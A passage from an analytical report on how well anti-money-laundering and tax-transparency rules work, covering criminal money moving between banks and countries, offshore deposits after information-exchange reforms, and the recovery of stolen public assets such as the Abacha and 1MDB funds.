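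Deposits at small banks fell where drug money was most common, but customers were moving to other banks, so the fall doesn't show that the rules drove criminals out. Most of those customers were presumably honest, and nobody knows how many criminals moved with them. Suspicious activity reports don't settle whether criminals moved. The trafficking counties' share of all reports rose from 74 percent in 2012 to 80 percent in both 2013 and 2014. Ağca and colleagues give three possible reasons, which their data cannot separate: large banks were better at spotting laundering, they filed more reports to protect themselves, or they took on more criminal customers.

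Launderers might also have moved their money into businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as restaurants and bars. Ağca and colleagues estimate that, compared with the same industries elsewhere, the number of establishments in trafficking counties rose by 3.4 percent in ordinary industries and by 0.4 percent in cash-intensive ones. They describe this as a contraction of cash-intensive businesses and take it as evidence against such a move. The estimates show slower relative growth, not a contraction. This is still evidence against a large move into cash businesses, but it does not show that the rules shut down any fronts for laundering.

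It is harder to rule out that criminals moved money from banks into property. Asking prices for homes rose by about 5 percent in the trafficking counties relative to others, and estimated home values rose by just under 2 percent. Ağca and colleagues think better access to credit is the more likely explanation, because prices rose most in poorer neighbourhoods, where they would not expect launderers to buy expensive homes. But Dutch offenders often bought modest homes, which weakens this argument.

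Judge and Kashyap describe how Congress realised that closer scrutiny of banks might push laundered money towards other financial firms, and imposed more duties on money transfer companies and similar businesses in 1994. Supervision of those businesses remained much weaker than that of banks. This history shows why displacement is likely, but not how much money moved.

### Movement between countries

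Gnutzmann, McCarthy and Unger (2008) argue that, in theory, a single country that tolerates laundering could attract all the world's criminal proceeds, because crime is now global. Police files don't support displacement on that scale. The Dutch offenders in Kruisbergen and colleagues' study mostly invested where they lived or came from, even though laxer countries were available.

Partial displacement is enough to mislead a study, however. Suppose two neighbouring countries have 1,000 frauds a year each, and one tightens its rules.

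| | Strict country | Neighbour | Apparent effect | True change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rules prevent 50 frauds | 950 | 1,000 | −50 | −50 |
| The rules move 50 frauds next door | 950 | 1,050 | −100 | 0 |

If strict rules only move crime to a neighbouring country, a study that compares the two countries would find twice as large an effect as if the rules had prevented the same amount of crime. Any finding that strict rules reduce crime should therefore be checked against what happened to crime in neighbouring countries. Fracassi and colleagues compared each country with similar countries rather than neighbours. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since money can move a long way.

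Fracassi and colleagues' results for trade may show some displacement. In the four years after an evaluation, a country's trade fell by 3.7 percent on average relative to the matched countries, mainly in goods that launderers can use to disguise payments. Some of the lost trade may have been laundering. If so, it probably moved elsewhere, since crime did not measurably fall. But stricter checks also make honest trade slower and more expensive, which could explain the whole decline. Foreign investment rose by 8 percent over the same period. The researchers attribute this to investors' greater confidence, though they also name foreign investment as one of the channels launderers use.

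FATF also publishes lists of countries with serious deficiencies, and foreign banks become more cautious about those countries once they are listed. Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016), in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*, studied this using data from SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment messages. They counted the messages sent on behalf of customers each month from January 2004 to August 2014, and compared listed countries with their own earlier record and with countries not listed at the time.

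Listed countries received 7 to 10 percent fewer payments, but the number they sent showed no consistent change. The decline was more likely in payments from countries with weak anti-money-laundering systems, although the researchers had expected banks in countries with strong systems to cut back most.

These are counts of messages, not sums of money, and they don't distinguish criminal payments from legitimate ones. A payment that passes through a bank in a third country usually appears as two separate messages, so its final destination is often unclear. A listing warns foreigners about a country but doesn't in itself make that country's rules stricter. The study is therefore good evidence that official warnings reduce payments, but weak evidence about how launderers behave. Other research on the lists is mixed. According to Collin and colleagues, a 2009 study of 38 tax havens found little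 effect on bank flows, while Fracassi and colleagues cite a 2019 study that found a significant fall in listed countries' cross-border bank liabilities.

### What launderers charge

Launderers' fees provide another test, which doesn't require an estimate of total crime. If the rules make laundering riskier or more laborious, launderers should charge more. *Turned Down for What?*, an article on how AML rules limit access to finance, argues that supporters have not shown that the rules made laundering significantly more expensive. Nazzari and Reuter's review also found no evidence of such an increase.

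The data for a proper test are missing. Levi and Reuter assumed the 10 and 15 percent fees in their calculations. Fees from individual criminal cases are hard to compare, because one launderer may only move cash across a border while another also provides a plausible explanation for it.

Researchers know more about what the rules cost honest customers. Stebunovs (2025), in *Clean Money, High Costs?*, found that laundering risk adds more to the cost of cross-border payments in rich countries with strong enforcement than in developing countries with weak enforcement. Even if strict rules don't raise the cost of laundering, they can thus make ordinary payments more expensive.

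Chinese money-laundering networks show why a low fee is hard to interpret. In August 2025 FinCEN, the US FIU, warned banks about these networks, which American officials have described as fast and cheap. They buy dollars from Mexican drug cartels and sell them to Chinese citizens who want to move more money abroad than their government allows. The network therefore has two sets of customers, and the second can pay for much of the service that the first receives. An invented example shows what this does to the fee:

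| For every $100 of drug money | Ordinary launderer, lax enforcement | Network with two sets of customers, strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Launderer's costs, including pay for the risk | $6 | $9 |
| Premium that buyers of dollars pay | $0 | $7 |
| Fee the drug dealer pays | $6 | $2 |

Stricter enforcement has raised the launderer's costs by half, but the fee the launderer charges the dealer has fallen by two-thirds because China's limits on moving money abroad created a group of people willing to pay extra for dollars. The lower fee is therefore not evidence that enforcement has weakened.

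Crypto services may have lowered fees by automating work that launderers used to do by hand. Weak enforcement probably lowered them too. Judge and Kashyap note that FinCEN confirmed in 2013 that existing AML duties applied to virtual currencies, but that compliance seems to have stayed low for years. Low fees in a market where regulators seldom enforced the rules would be weak evidence of what the rules achieve when enforced.

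Fees may also fall because there is less criminal money to launder, or because more offenders spend it directly. Either change would reduce the amount launderers handle, whereas cheaper technology or a new group of customers should increase it.

A dealer deciding whether to stay in business cares how much laundering costs him, whatever the reason for the price. In the example, it takes 2 percent of his money. The rules may be why he pays anything at all, but a cost that small gives him little reason to quit.

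### How large the effect could be

The evidence is consistent with no deterrent effect and with a reduction in crime of a few percent. Given the American figures, tougher enforcement is unlikely to have cut robbery in the trafficking counties by much more than 4 percent, or property crime by much more than 7 percent, relative to other counties. Levi and Reuter estimated that a large rise in launderers' fees would add at most 1.25 percent to drug prices. If users bought 1 percent less for every 1 percent rise in price, consumption would fall by the same percentage. For fraud and corruption, the only evidence is the comparison by Fracassi and colleagues, which relies on noisy crime data. The effect on those crimes could be larger, but no one has found a larger effect.

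All of these studies measure what happened when governments tightened existing rules. The first rules may have achieved more than later additions. Most American criminals would probably find life easier if banks still accepted their cash without questions, as they did before 1970. This is a theoretical reason, though not measured evidence, to believe that the rules as a whole prevent some crime.

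If the rules deterred enough crime to reduce criminal proceeds by 3 percent, they would keep about twice as much money from offenders as the 1.6 percent that British authorities recover by all methods. None of the studies above could reliably have detected a reduction that small. Defenders are therefore right that the interception rate could leave out most of what the rules achieve, but they can't show that it does.

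### A study that could settle it

The most convincing test would be an experiment. A government planning a new AML rule could introduce it in some randomly chosen regions a few years before the others, so that wealth, policing and earlier crime should not differ systematically between the two groups.

The researchers would need to track all three outcomes described at the start of this section. For crime, they should use measures that don't depend on how hard the police look, such as surveys of fraud victims and traces of drugs in waste water. They should compare crimes that depend on laundering with crimes that don't, because a general fall in crime would affect both. They would also need data on deposits at every bank, on cash and property purchases, and on crime in neighbouring regions, to see whether offenders had merely moved their money or their crimes elsewhere.

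The experiment would have to be large and run for longer than four years. Ağca and colleagues would have needed more than ten times as much independent data as they had to tell a 2 percent fall in property crime from no change. Another difficulty is that many banks operate nationwide and may prefer to apply a new rule everywhere at once. A cheaper option would be for supervisors to choose at random which small banks and money transfer firms to inspect first. That could show whether customers leave a firm after an inspection and where they go, but probably not whether crime falls, since an offender can easily change firms.

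The researchers should publish their predictions before they see the results, whichever design they choose. Collin and colleagues did so, and some of their predictions were wrong. Publishing predictions would also address the critics' complaint that officials can treat any result as a success.

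## What happened when governments pursued hidden offshore wealth

Displacement is easier to measure for tax evasion than for drug dealing or fraud, because official statistics record foreigners' deposits in tax havens every quarter and the reforms that threatened to expose those deposits came at known dates. Researchers can therefore track what happened to French money in Swiss banks, and in other havens, after France and Switzerland signed an agreement.

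Holding money in a haven is legal if the owner declares the income from it at home. Before the reforms, owners failed to report more than 90 percent of offshore financial wealth, according to *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?* (Parrinello, 2026), a review of research by the EU Tax Observatory in Paris.

### Treaties that required a suspect

In April 2009 the G20 governments threatened sanctions against havens that refused to share bank information. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, asked each haven to sign at least 12 treaties agreeing to share it, and the havens signed more than 300 by the end of the year. Almost a third of that year's treaties were between one haven and another, and these did nothing for the countries losing tax.

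The treaties were also weak because a haven had to answer only requests that concerned a particular taxpayer and were backed by a well-documented suspicion. Between 2006 and 2010, the United States made 894 requests under its more than 80 tax treaties, although a single Swiss bank had admitted to having over 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

In *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, Johannesen and Zucman (2014) measured how the treaties affected deposits in havens. They used confidential figures from the Bank for International Settlements on deposits in 13 havens, broken down by the owner's country, from late 2003 to mid-2011. They compared pairs of countries that signed a treaty with pairs that did not. A treaty reduced deposits by about 11 percent. Some deposits belong to companies that the treaties don't affect. If tax evaders owned half of the total, as the researchers assume, evaders'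 deposits fell by about 22 percent.

Most of this money seems to have gone to other havens. After each treaty a country signed with a haven, its residents' deposits rose by about 1.2 percent in every haven that had no treaty with it. If there were ten havens of equal size and only one signed, the other nine would together gain almost as much as it lost. Total deposits in havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011. Cyprus signed two treaties that met the OECD's standard and its deposits grew by 60 percent, while Guernsey signed 19 and lost 15 percent.

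In one case, someone secretly recorded one of France's richest people and her wealth manager discussing her two undeclared Swiss accounts, which held $160 million. He suggested moving the money to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had agreed to share information with France. The money returned to France only after the recordings became public.

A general decline in banking in the havens that signed treaties is an unlikely explanation, because deposits that banks hold with each other did not fall afterwards. Those deposits are unrelated to personal tax evasion.

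Owners could also have declared their money and left it where it was, which deposit figures would not show. Johannesen and Zucman checked this for Switzerland, where EU residents could avoid a withholding tax by declaring their interest income at home. Owners declared only about 10 to 20 percent of this income, and the share rose no faster in the 15 EU countries that had signed treaties with Switzerland than in the 12 that had not. Across rich countries, the OECD counted almost €14 billion of extra tax from offshore account holders from 2009 to 2011. Johannesen and Zucman estimate that this corresponds to about $350 billion of disclosed assets, or 6 percent of the roughly $6 trillion that households held in havens.

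*Tax Evasion in New Disguise?* (Menkhoff and Miethe 2017, updated 2019), which used data up to 2017, found a larger but temporary effect. It estimated that the treaties reduced deposits by 27.5 percent, but the effect faded over time, and treaties signed after 2010 had no effect. The 2019 version adds that movement between havens cannot explain the whole fall, but it found no evidence that owners had made their money legal. Some of the money may have gone into assets that deposit statistics don't cover.

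### Automatic exchange

In 2014 governments agreed on the Common Reporting Standard (CRS), under which they share account information without first having to suspect the account holder of anything. Every year, banks and other financial firms must identify customers who live abroad and report their balances and investment income to the local tax authority, which passes the reports to the country where the customer lives. By 2022 the CRS covered about €12.6 trillion of wealth and 118 tax administrations.

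Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020), in *Cross border tax evasion after the common reporting standard*, found that the CRS reduced deposits in havens by 11.5 percent (14 percent in their 2019 draft). Using data for 2014 to 2017, they compared havens with other countries, where the CRS should not have reduced deposits. They also found that the United States, which had not joined the CRS, became an attractive place for foreign deposits. A separate US law makes foreign banks report on their American customers, but a German's account in Miami falls outside the CRS.

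| Study | Reform | Fall in haven deposits | Sign of relocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johannesen and Zucman | Exchange on request, data to 2011 | 11% | Deposits rose in havens without a treaty |
| Menkhoff and Miethe | Exchange on request, data to 2017 | 27.5% | Relocation explains only part of the fall |
| Casi and colleagues | Automatic exchange, data to 2017 | 11.5% | The United States attracted deposits |

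These percentages don't measure how much evasion fell. A German who declares his Swiss account and leaves the money there stops evading tax, but Swiss deposits stay the same. If he instead moves the money to Miami without declaring it, Swiss deposits fall even though he evades as much tax as before.

Joining the CRS did not guarantee that a haven's banks would report properly. Parrinello cites a 2023 study in which strong enforcement by havens increased repatriation by up to 73 percent, while weak enforcement had no effect. *When Bankers Become Informants* (Bomare and Collin, 2025) uses leaked records from an Isle of Man bank to show one of the gaps. The bank had no duty to report 81 percent of the wealth that residents of participating countries held there. The rules let it leave the reporting to funds, trust companies and similar firms, and clients controlled some of the firms that had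 to report on them.

Some people may have changed their apparent home country instead of moving their money. Several countries sell citizenship, sometimes for as little as $100,000, and if a customer presents the new passport, the bank may report his account to the wrong government. According to research that Parrinello cites, deposits in havens from countries with such schemes rose by about 50 percent after the schemes began.

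### From bank accounts to British property

The CRS covers financial assets but not property. In *Will we ever be able to track offshore wealth?*, Bomare and Le Guern Herry (2022) tested whether owners of offshore wealth took advantage of this. They studied purchases of property in England and Wales by foreign companies. The land registry records where each company is incorporated but not who owns it, so they used the Panama Papers and other leaked files to find out which havens were most popular with residents of the countries that adopted the CRS early.

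For 14 years, companies from those havens and companies from other havens had followed similar investment patterns, but the two groups diverged sharply after governments committed to automatic exchange in 2013 and 2014. Bomare and Le Guern Herry estimate that the CRS brought an extra £16 to £19 billion into property in England and Wales by the end of 2016, at least a quarter of what foreign companies spent on property there over the period.

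Owners could be identified for only 2.8 percent of purchases. Among these owners, residents of countries that had committed to the CRS increased their purchases more than others did, as the theory predicts. The largest group of buyers lived in the United Kingdom. Some of them may have wanted a tax saving that was legal at the time, since buying a home in one's own country doesn't normally require a foreign company.

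The increase was clearest among buyers from countries with high income tax, which suggests that they wanted to avoid tax rather than publicity. But the increase among buyers from low-tax countries was estimated so imprecisely that it could have been just as large.

The share of the money leaving havens that went into property is harder to estimate. In 2022 Bomare and Le Guern Herry estimated that roughly £330 billion had left havens and that 24 to 27 percent of it had gone into property worldwide. To get the worldwide property figure, they multiplied their British estimate by five, because a property broker had put the UK's share of the world's cross-border property deals at about 20 percent.

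Parrinello gives a newer estimate of about 9 percent, or $45 billion, for British property alone, up from 5 to 6 percent in the 2022 paper. Multiplying the new percentage by five would put 45 percent of the money in property worldwide, but that total depends heavily on the broker's figure. *Avoiding Transparency through Offshore Real Estate* (Bomare and Le Guern Herry, 2025), a later version of the study, also reports the main finding that owners replaced financial assets with property.

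Governments have begun to close this gap. By January 2026, 26 countries had committed to exchanging information on property and 76 on crypto-assets, with the first exchanges due in 2028. Britain also requires foreign companies that own property there to disclose who ultimately owns or controls them. *The End of Londongrad?* (Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi, 2025) found that this requirement deterred some anonymous investment, but found no strong evidence that buyers switched to suspicious British companies instead. Some owners still stayed hidden because the government had not fully implemented the policy.

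### Evidence that owners complied

The strongest evidence of real compliance comes from Denmark, where researchers had tax records as well as deposit statistics. Boas, Johannesen and colleagues (2024), in *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World*, found that automatic exchange closed about 70 percent of the offshore tax gap, the tax Denmark was losing on hidden foreign wealth. Some owners began declaring the income, and auditors used the new reports to catch others, but the largest response was repatriation. Johannesen and Zucman had found no significant repatriation after the earlier treaties.

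Denmark may not be typical. The Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation's *The Compliance Effects of Automatic Information Exchange* warns that developing countries may benefit less because they have less capacity to process reports from foreign banks.

The worldwide estimate in the EU Tax Observatory's *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* (Alstadsaeter, Godar and colleagues, 2023) relies on the same Danish evidence. The report concluded that offshore evasion by wealthy individuals had declined, as eucrim's *Research Team Published 2024 Report on Global Tax Evasion* notes. In Denmark, the amount hidden from the tax authorities fell to about a third of its former level. The report's three scenarios for untaxed offshore wealth assume that other countries had similar or weaker results, so they are not independent evidence that those countries did as well.

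Another Observatory finding suggests a smaller improvement elsewhere. The wealth that havens report under the CRS is about 40 percent below what researchers estimate they hold. If tax authorities could see everything that havens reported, the hidden share would have fallen from over 90 percent to about 40 percent, a reduction of a little more than half. The actual reduction may be smaller, because authorities can't trace some reports to a person. Danish and British authorities could identify the true owners of only 60 percent of the passive companies in their reports. Such companies mainly hold investments and are more common in havens than elsewhere.

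Voluntary disclosures provide more evidence of compliance. Norway let evaders come forward without penalties or criminal charges, while Britain charged penalties. Around 2014, the number of evaders coming forward rose proportionally more in Norway than in Britain. Disclosures did not peak in Britain, and Bomare and Le Guern Herry take this as a sign that evaders there preferred buying property to complying.

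But British disclosures were substantial. The most popular scheme, which ran from 2009 to 2015, attracted about 6,000 disclosures with an average settlement of £180,000, or almost £1.1 billion in total. If these evaders paid about 5 percent of their assets in tax and penalties, the OECD's figure for Britain, they disclosed about £22 billion. That is slightly more than the estimated amount that people worldwide moved into property in England and Wales because of the CRS, although the disclosures took place over a longer period.

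None of this shows up in the total amount of wealth offshore. *Global Offshore Wealth, 2001–2023* (Faye, Godar and colleagues, 2025) finds that the total has stayed broadly stable relative to world GDP. *Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency* (Godar and Vergara, 2026) puts it at around 7 percent of households' net financial wealth throughout the period. The wealth has moved from Switzerland towards Asian financial centres, Britain and the United States. The total need not fall when owners start paying tax, so it is a poor measure of whether the reforms worked.

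AML rules contributed to the improvement. Banks can tell tax authorities who owns an account partly because AML rules already require them to find out. Owners pay more tax as a result, and no interception rate includes this benefit.

### When wealth moved and when it came into the open

When owners of hidden wealth had another safe place to put it, enforcement mostly led them to move it there. In 2009, a country that signed a treaty with one haven still had no treaty with dozens of others, and even the haven that signed would share information only about people the tax authority already suspected. The Common Reporting Standard (CRS) removed most of these alternatives, but it did not cover the United States or real estate, and some money moved into both.

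Enforcement exposed hidden offshore wealth when almost all the places likely to hold it sent reports automatically and the owner's tax authority could use them. Havens also had to make their financial firms comply. The Common Reporting Standard (CRS) widened coverage and made exchange automatic at the same time, so the studies can't show which change mattered more. Lenient settlement terms probably helped too, but the evidence is mainly a comparison of Norway and Britain, which differ in other ways.

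### Why drug money may respond differently

Unlike traffickers, most tax evaders can declare their hidden money and keep most of it. A dentist with an undeclared Swiss account usually earned the money lawfully, so he can tell the tax authority about it and pay perhaps 5 percent of the balance in tax and penalties. If the dealer in the opening example explained where his 250,000 came from, he could lose all of it and go to prison. Under the pressure that leads the dentist to declare his account, the dealer would instead move the money again, spend it or stop dealing. The Danish results are therefore weak evidence of how much criminal money stricter rules would bring into the open.

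Evaders are also easier to identify. The CRS works best when a customer holds an account in his own name and his home country is known. Some tax authorities could match 82 to 96 percent of such accounts to a taxpayer. If a trafficker uses another person's name, the report would identify the wrong person. Even when the report is accurate, rules restricting CRS data to tax purposes can prevent the police from using it.

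The evidence of relocation may apply more readily to traffickers. If people who could have settled cheaply still moved their money to havens without a treaty, traffickers, who cannot settle, have an even stronger reason to do so. But drug dealers receive much of their income in cash, which deposit statistics leave out, and the Dutch offenders described earlier mostly invested in countries they knew.

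## How much stolen public money is recovered

The available figures suggest that the money returned in an average year is about 1 percent of what corrupt officials steal, though nobody has a good estimate of how much they steal. These officials often keep their money abroad, as tax evaders do, but like drug dealers they could lose all of it if they declared it. A minister still in office may also control the police responsible for finding it.

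### From the foreign account back to the treasury

Suppose a minister moves 50 million from a road-building fund into a company's foreign bank account. Investigators first have to find the account and show that he controls the company. In 2020 the Stolen Asset Recovery Initiative (StAR), a partnership between the World Bank and UNODC, asked governments to rate 25 possible obstacles to recovery on a scale of 1 to 5. Countries that had lost money to corruption gave the highest score, 3.48, to the difficulty of identifying true owners, according to the United Nations' *Collection of information on international asset returns* (2023).

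The country where the stolen money is held has to freeze the account. The traditional route is mutual legal assistance, in which one state formally asks another for evidence or a freezing order, but a minister who stole the money can empty the account while the request is pending. In a survey of governments, unanswered requests and overly broad refusals were the worst obstacle overall.

The country holding the money can also act without being asked. Of the 153 returns that governments reported for 2010 to 2023, about 35 percent began with a domestic police investigation and 48 percent with a request from the country of origin. Banks' reports may have prompted some of those investigations, but there is little direct evidence of this. *Uneven Recovery* (Brimbeuf 2025), written for the French branch of the anti-corruption group Transparency International, analysed 556 cases in StAR's public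 database. An FIU had suspended a suspicious transaction in only 3 percent of them, always alongside another procedure. In 42 percent, the database doesn't show what started the case.

Next, prosecutors have to prove that the 50 million came from the road fund. Countries that hold stolen assets rated this as their main obstacle, tied with differences in the proof each legal system requires. The evidence is usually in the minister's own country, where weak courts or political interference can stop the case.

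A court must then confiscate the money. About half of the reported returns involved a criminal conviction, 30 percent confiscation without one, and 22 percent a settlement (some used more than one method). An order from one country may have no force in another, especially if nobody has been convicted. Only 4 percent of returns relied on a foreign order of that kind.

Even after confiscation, the money may stay in the country that confiscated it. In 2016 the telecoms company VimpelCom paid $397.5 million in the Netherlands to settle a case about bribes to Uzbek officials. The Dutch treasury kept the money because, Brimbeuf writes, the country had no legal framework for sending it to Uzbekistan.

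### What governments have frozen and returned

StAR and the OECD twice surveyed the OECD's members about corruption money from other countries. StAR's *Few and Far* (2014) combines the results:

| | Frozen | Returned |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–09 | $1,225 million | $276.3 million |
| 2010–June 2012 | $1,398 million | $147.2 million |
| Total | $2,623 million | $423.5 million |

The $423.5 million returned was 16 percent of the sum frozen, but many of the later freezes were too recent to have led to a return. StAR compared the totals with its estimate that officials in developing and transition countries stole $20 to $40 billion a year. At that rate, they would have stolen $130 to $260 billion over six and a half years, and the returns would be 0.16 to 0.33 percent of that.

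The surveys left out financial centres that don't belong to the OECD, such as Singapore and Jersey, and 14 of the 34 members did not answer the second survey. The United Nations count for 2010 to mid-2023 covers any country that replied, and totals $4.37 billion, or about $320 million a year. That is between 0.8 and 1.6 percent of the same estimate of annual theft.

The increase may be due more to wider coverage and two large cases than to better enforcement. Malaysia and Nigeria received more than half of the $4.37 billion. The total is also incomplete. The United States described the cases it reported as examples, and Switzerland reported returning $387 million but said it had returned over $2 billion in 30 years.

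StAR's database fills some of these gaps with court records, press releases and news reports. When StAR relaunched the database in December 2023, it listed more than $10 billion returned since 1997, or about $370 million a year.

StAR's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) gives a larger figure, $16.5 billion, and *Project background*, a page by the UNCAC Coalition, a network of anti-corruption groups, gives $17 billion for 567 cases. Both figures include money that has only been frozen as well as money that has been returned, so neither measures recovery. Of the cases Brimbeuf analysed, 212 (38 percent) had ended in a return.

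The database's recovery rate looks even higher by value. If over $10 billion of the $16.5 billion has been returned, the share is above 60 percent, compared with 16 percent in the OECD surveys. The database's share is probably higher partly because successes are easier to find. Brimbeuf (2026) points out in *What global data tells us about asset recovery* that half the states that belong to the UN's anti-corruption treaty, including Germany, the Netherlands and Canada, have never answered StAR's questionnaires.

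Recovery is also slow. Among database entries with dates, excluding those that show no time between steps, assets typically took about four and a half years to go from freezing to confiscation and almost three more to be returned. In 2024, StAR and its partners arranged more than 80 meetings between governments. StAR's list of notable progress that year contains several freezes and seizures but only one return, of $53 million from the United States to Nigeria.

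### How much officials steal

The estimate of $20 to $40 billion a year is less reliable than the count of returns. StAR assembled it in 2007 from other people's approximations, choosing the more conservative ones, and acknowledged in 2014 that critics had found flaws in the methods. It covers only developing and transition countries, but some of the returned money went to rich ones. Comparing it with returns up to 2023 assumes that theft has not grown since 2007.

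Estimates of the amount stolen vary widely even for a heavily investigated ruler. General Sani Abacha governed Nigeria from 1993 until his death in 1998. A Nigerian panel reported in 1999 that $1,491 million and £416 million had been stolen, according to BusinessDay, a Nigerian newspaper. That is about $2.2 billion at the exchange rate of the time. The usual estimate today is $3 to $5 billion. If investigators with access to Abacha's records can't settle the amount to within a factor of two, any estimate of the world total, which includes undiscovered thefts, must be much less certain.

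The true recovery rate could therefore be several times higher than 1 percent, but probably not ten times higher. If the $320 million recovered each year were a tenth of what officials steal, theft across all developing and transition countries would total only $3.2 billion a year. By the panel's low estimate, Abacha alone took almost $500 million a year, so seven rulers stealing at that rate would account for the whole amount.

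### Abacha's money

Nigeria has been recovering Abacha's money for more than a quarter of a century. The main returns from abroad are:

| When | Where the money was | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| By 2005 | Switzerland | $723 million |
| After a 2017 agreement | Switzerland | $322 million |
| 2020 | Jersey, under an American order | $311.7 million |
| 2022 | United Kingdom, under the same order | $20.6 million |
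| Announced January 2026 | Jersey | $9.5 million |

These payments add up to almost $1.4 billion, between 28 and 46 percent of the $3 to $5 billion. The list is incomplete, and BusinessDay puts Nigeria's total recoveries at $2.6 billion. Sources also disagree about individual payments. The first Swiss figure comes from StAR, but The Eagle Online's *We've returned all Abacha loot amounting to over $1b to Nigeria* reports that a Swiss ambassador gave it as $752 million. *Jersey to repatriate over $9.5m Abacha loot to Nigeria* (John, 2026) reports the most recent payment.

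In the American part of the case, prosecutors filed a claim for more than $625 million, and in 2014 a court ordered the forfeiture of about $500 million in accounts around the world. By November 2022 the United States had returned $332.4 million, about half of the original claim, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Repatriates Over $20 Million in Assets*.

Some of the returned money may have been stolen again. Transparency International's *Returning Nigerians' stolen millions* reports that a significant part of the $723 million is unaccounted for. Switzerland therefore made World Bank monitoring a condition of returning the next $322 million.

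### 1MDB

The Malaysian case moved much faster. American prosecutors have alleged that officials and their associates took more than $4.5 billion from 1Malaysia Development Berhad (1MDB), a state investment fund. Between 2018 and 2023, Malaysia received eight returns of money connected with the fund, worth about $1.2 billion, or roughly 27 percent of the amount allegedly stolen.

Abacha's family had kept much of its money in bank accounts, but some of the 1MDB money had gone into luxuries that lost value. One was the superyacht *Equanimity*, which cost $250 million. Indonesia, with American help, handed it over to Malaysia, which sold it for $126 million. The amount recovered is therefore $250 million if the yacht is valued at its purchase price, or $126 million if it is valued at its sale price. The United Nations total uses the sale price.

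Malaysia also reached a $3.9 billion settlement with Goldman Sachs, the American bank that had raised money for the fund. The $1.2 billion excludes this settlement. Including it would bring the total to about $5.1 billion, more than the amount allegedly stolen, but the bank paid that money to settle, and the people who took the original billions did not have to return them.

### Why these cases went well

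In both cases, the people suspected of the theft had lost power. Nigeria began its investigation after Abacha died. The returns to Malaysia began in 2018, the year Najib Razak, the prime minister at the centre of the scandal, lost an election. The new governments had a reason to ask for the money and could supply evidence their predecessors would have withheld.

Swiss law also helped, because courts presumed that the Abacha family's frozen funds came from crime. For most of the money, the family did not try to prove otherwise. This removed what countries holding stolen assets rate as the biggest obstacle to recovery. The American claim was a civil forfeiture, so it could go ahead even though Abacha was dead. With hundreds of millions at stake, governments could also justify paying lawyers and investigators for years.

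Few cases have all these advantages. Investigators typically find foreign corruption money only after a regime has fallen, according to J. C. Sharman, who studied the United States, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Australia as destinations for such money. Brimbeuf cites newer research showing that some financial centres are more willing to prosecute exiled former officials than people still in power. She found that money was less likely to go back to autocracies than to more democratic countries, though her data are too patchy to show why.

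Sharman (2017), in *The Despot's Guide to Wealth Management*, doubts that the rules against hosting stolen money are working, because leaders continue to steal and their money still reaches all four countries he studies. In *On Kleptocracy*, an extract from the same book, he puts the amount returned worldwide at around $5 billion. After subtracting legal fees, the cost of investigations and money stolen again after its return, he considers the financial rewards "meagre". He finds too little evidence to say whether the rules deter officials from stealing. Some may have just moved their money elsewhere, and the people he interviewed often named Dubai and Latvia as alternatives.

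Sharman thinks the campaign does better at holding leaders to account, since targeting a ruler's foreign wealth may be the only remedy when courts at home won't act against him. But he argues that public condemnation could achieve much of this more cheaply.

### Britain's recent freezes

British authorities have recently frozen far more money in grand corruption cases. Taylor reports £590.3 million for the year to March 2026. That is about half of the £1.2 billion in corrupt funds that the authorities froze or confiscated from 2006 to 2023, according to Spotlight on Corruption's *UK must up its game on asset recovery*.

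Confiscation has been much slower than freezing. One long-running British programme had confiscated £286.8 million since 2015, less than half of what the authorities froze in that single year.

Spotlight on Corruption estimates that about £307 million, a quarter of the £1.2 billion, went back to the countries it came from. Without a disputed £199 million settlement with the Pakistani businessman Malik Riaz, the total would be £108 million. The United States returned a larger share, $1.6 billion of the $3.4 billion it froze between 2010 and 2022.

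If a quarter of the £590.3 million also goes back, the countries of origin will receive about £150 million. At the usual pace, most of it would arrive in the early 2030s.

### Why sanctions freezes are not recoveries

A much larger sum, £24.4 billion, was frozen in the UK under sanctions in 2023. Governments impose sanctions to put pressure on a person, company or state, and can freeze property without a court finding that it came from crime. The owner still owns the property but cannot use it unless the government lifts the sanctions.

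Libya shows how badly such freezes can distort the figures. In 2011 the UN Security Council ordered countries to freeze the assets of Muammar Gaddafi's government, including those of the central bank and the state investment fund. The Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom told StAR that they had frozen $25.6 billion. Much of this was the Libyan state's own property, and nobody could separate out the stolen part, so StAR excluded all of it. OECD members froze $1.4 billion in ordinary corruption cases from 2010 to mid-2012, which would have been only 5 percent of the total if StAR had included the Libyan assets.

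Lifting a freeze can also look like a recovery. According to a report to the UN Human Rights Council, countries had returned or released $3.6 billion of the Libyan assets, more than eight times the total OECD members returned in corruption cases from 2006 to mid-2012. But giving a central bank access to its own reserves does not recover stolen money.

Adding the £24.4 billion under sanctions to the British figures would be just as misleading. The Home Office estimates that criminals took in £21.9 billion during a year in England and Wales, so the interception rate would exceed 100 percent.

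## Whether more could be intercepted with different priorities

In 2011 UNODC found that authorities seized over 40 percent of the world's cocaine and over 20 percent of its opiates, but only about 0.2 percent of laundered money. The gap suggests that governments could seize much more money if they gave the work more staff, better incentives and stronger laws. The opposing view is that authorities already seize most of what investigators can reach and courts can link to a crime.

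### Why drugs are easier to seize

Drugs are illegal in themselves, so a customs officer who finds cocaine in a container can seize it without asking where it came from. If the officer finds banknotes, a court has to decide whether they are the proceeds of crime. Drugs also have to cross borders physically, and a shipment from Colombia to Britain passes several points where somebody might search it. Criminal money can make the same journey by bank transfer in seconds, among a huge number of lawful transfers.

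The 40 percent figure also overstates what traffickers lose, because cocaine is cheap until it gets close to the customer. UNODC estimated production costs in 2009 at $1 billion. If that included the seized cocaine, then 40 percent of the cocaine cost about $400 million to produce, or 0.5 percent of the $85 billion in retail sales. Traffickers lost more than that, since some cocaine is seized after they have paid to move it. Even so, the gap between the interception rates for drugs and laundered funds is much smaller than two hundred to one when measured in money.

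The drug figure is also uncertain. FATF's early estimates of the drug trade assumed that the authorities intercepted 10 percent of it. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about priorities, and the results of efforts to intercept more are better evidence.

### What happened when Britain tried harder

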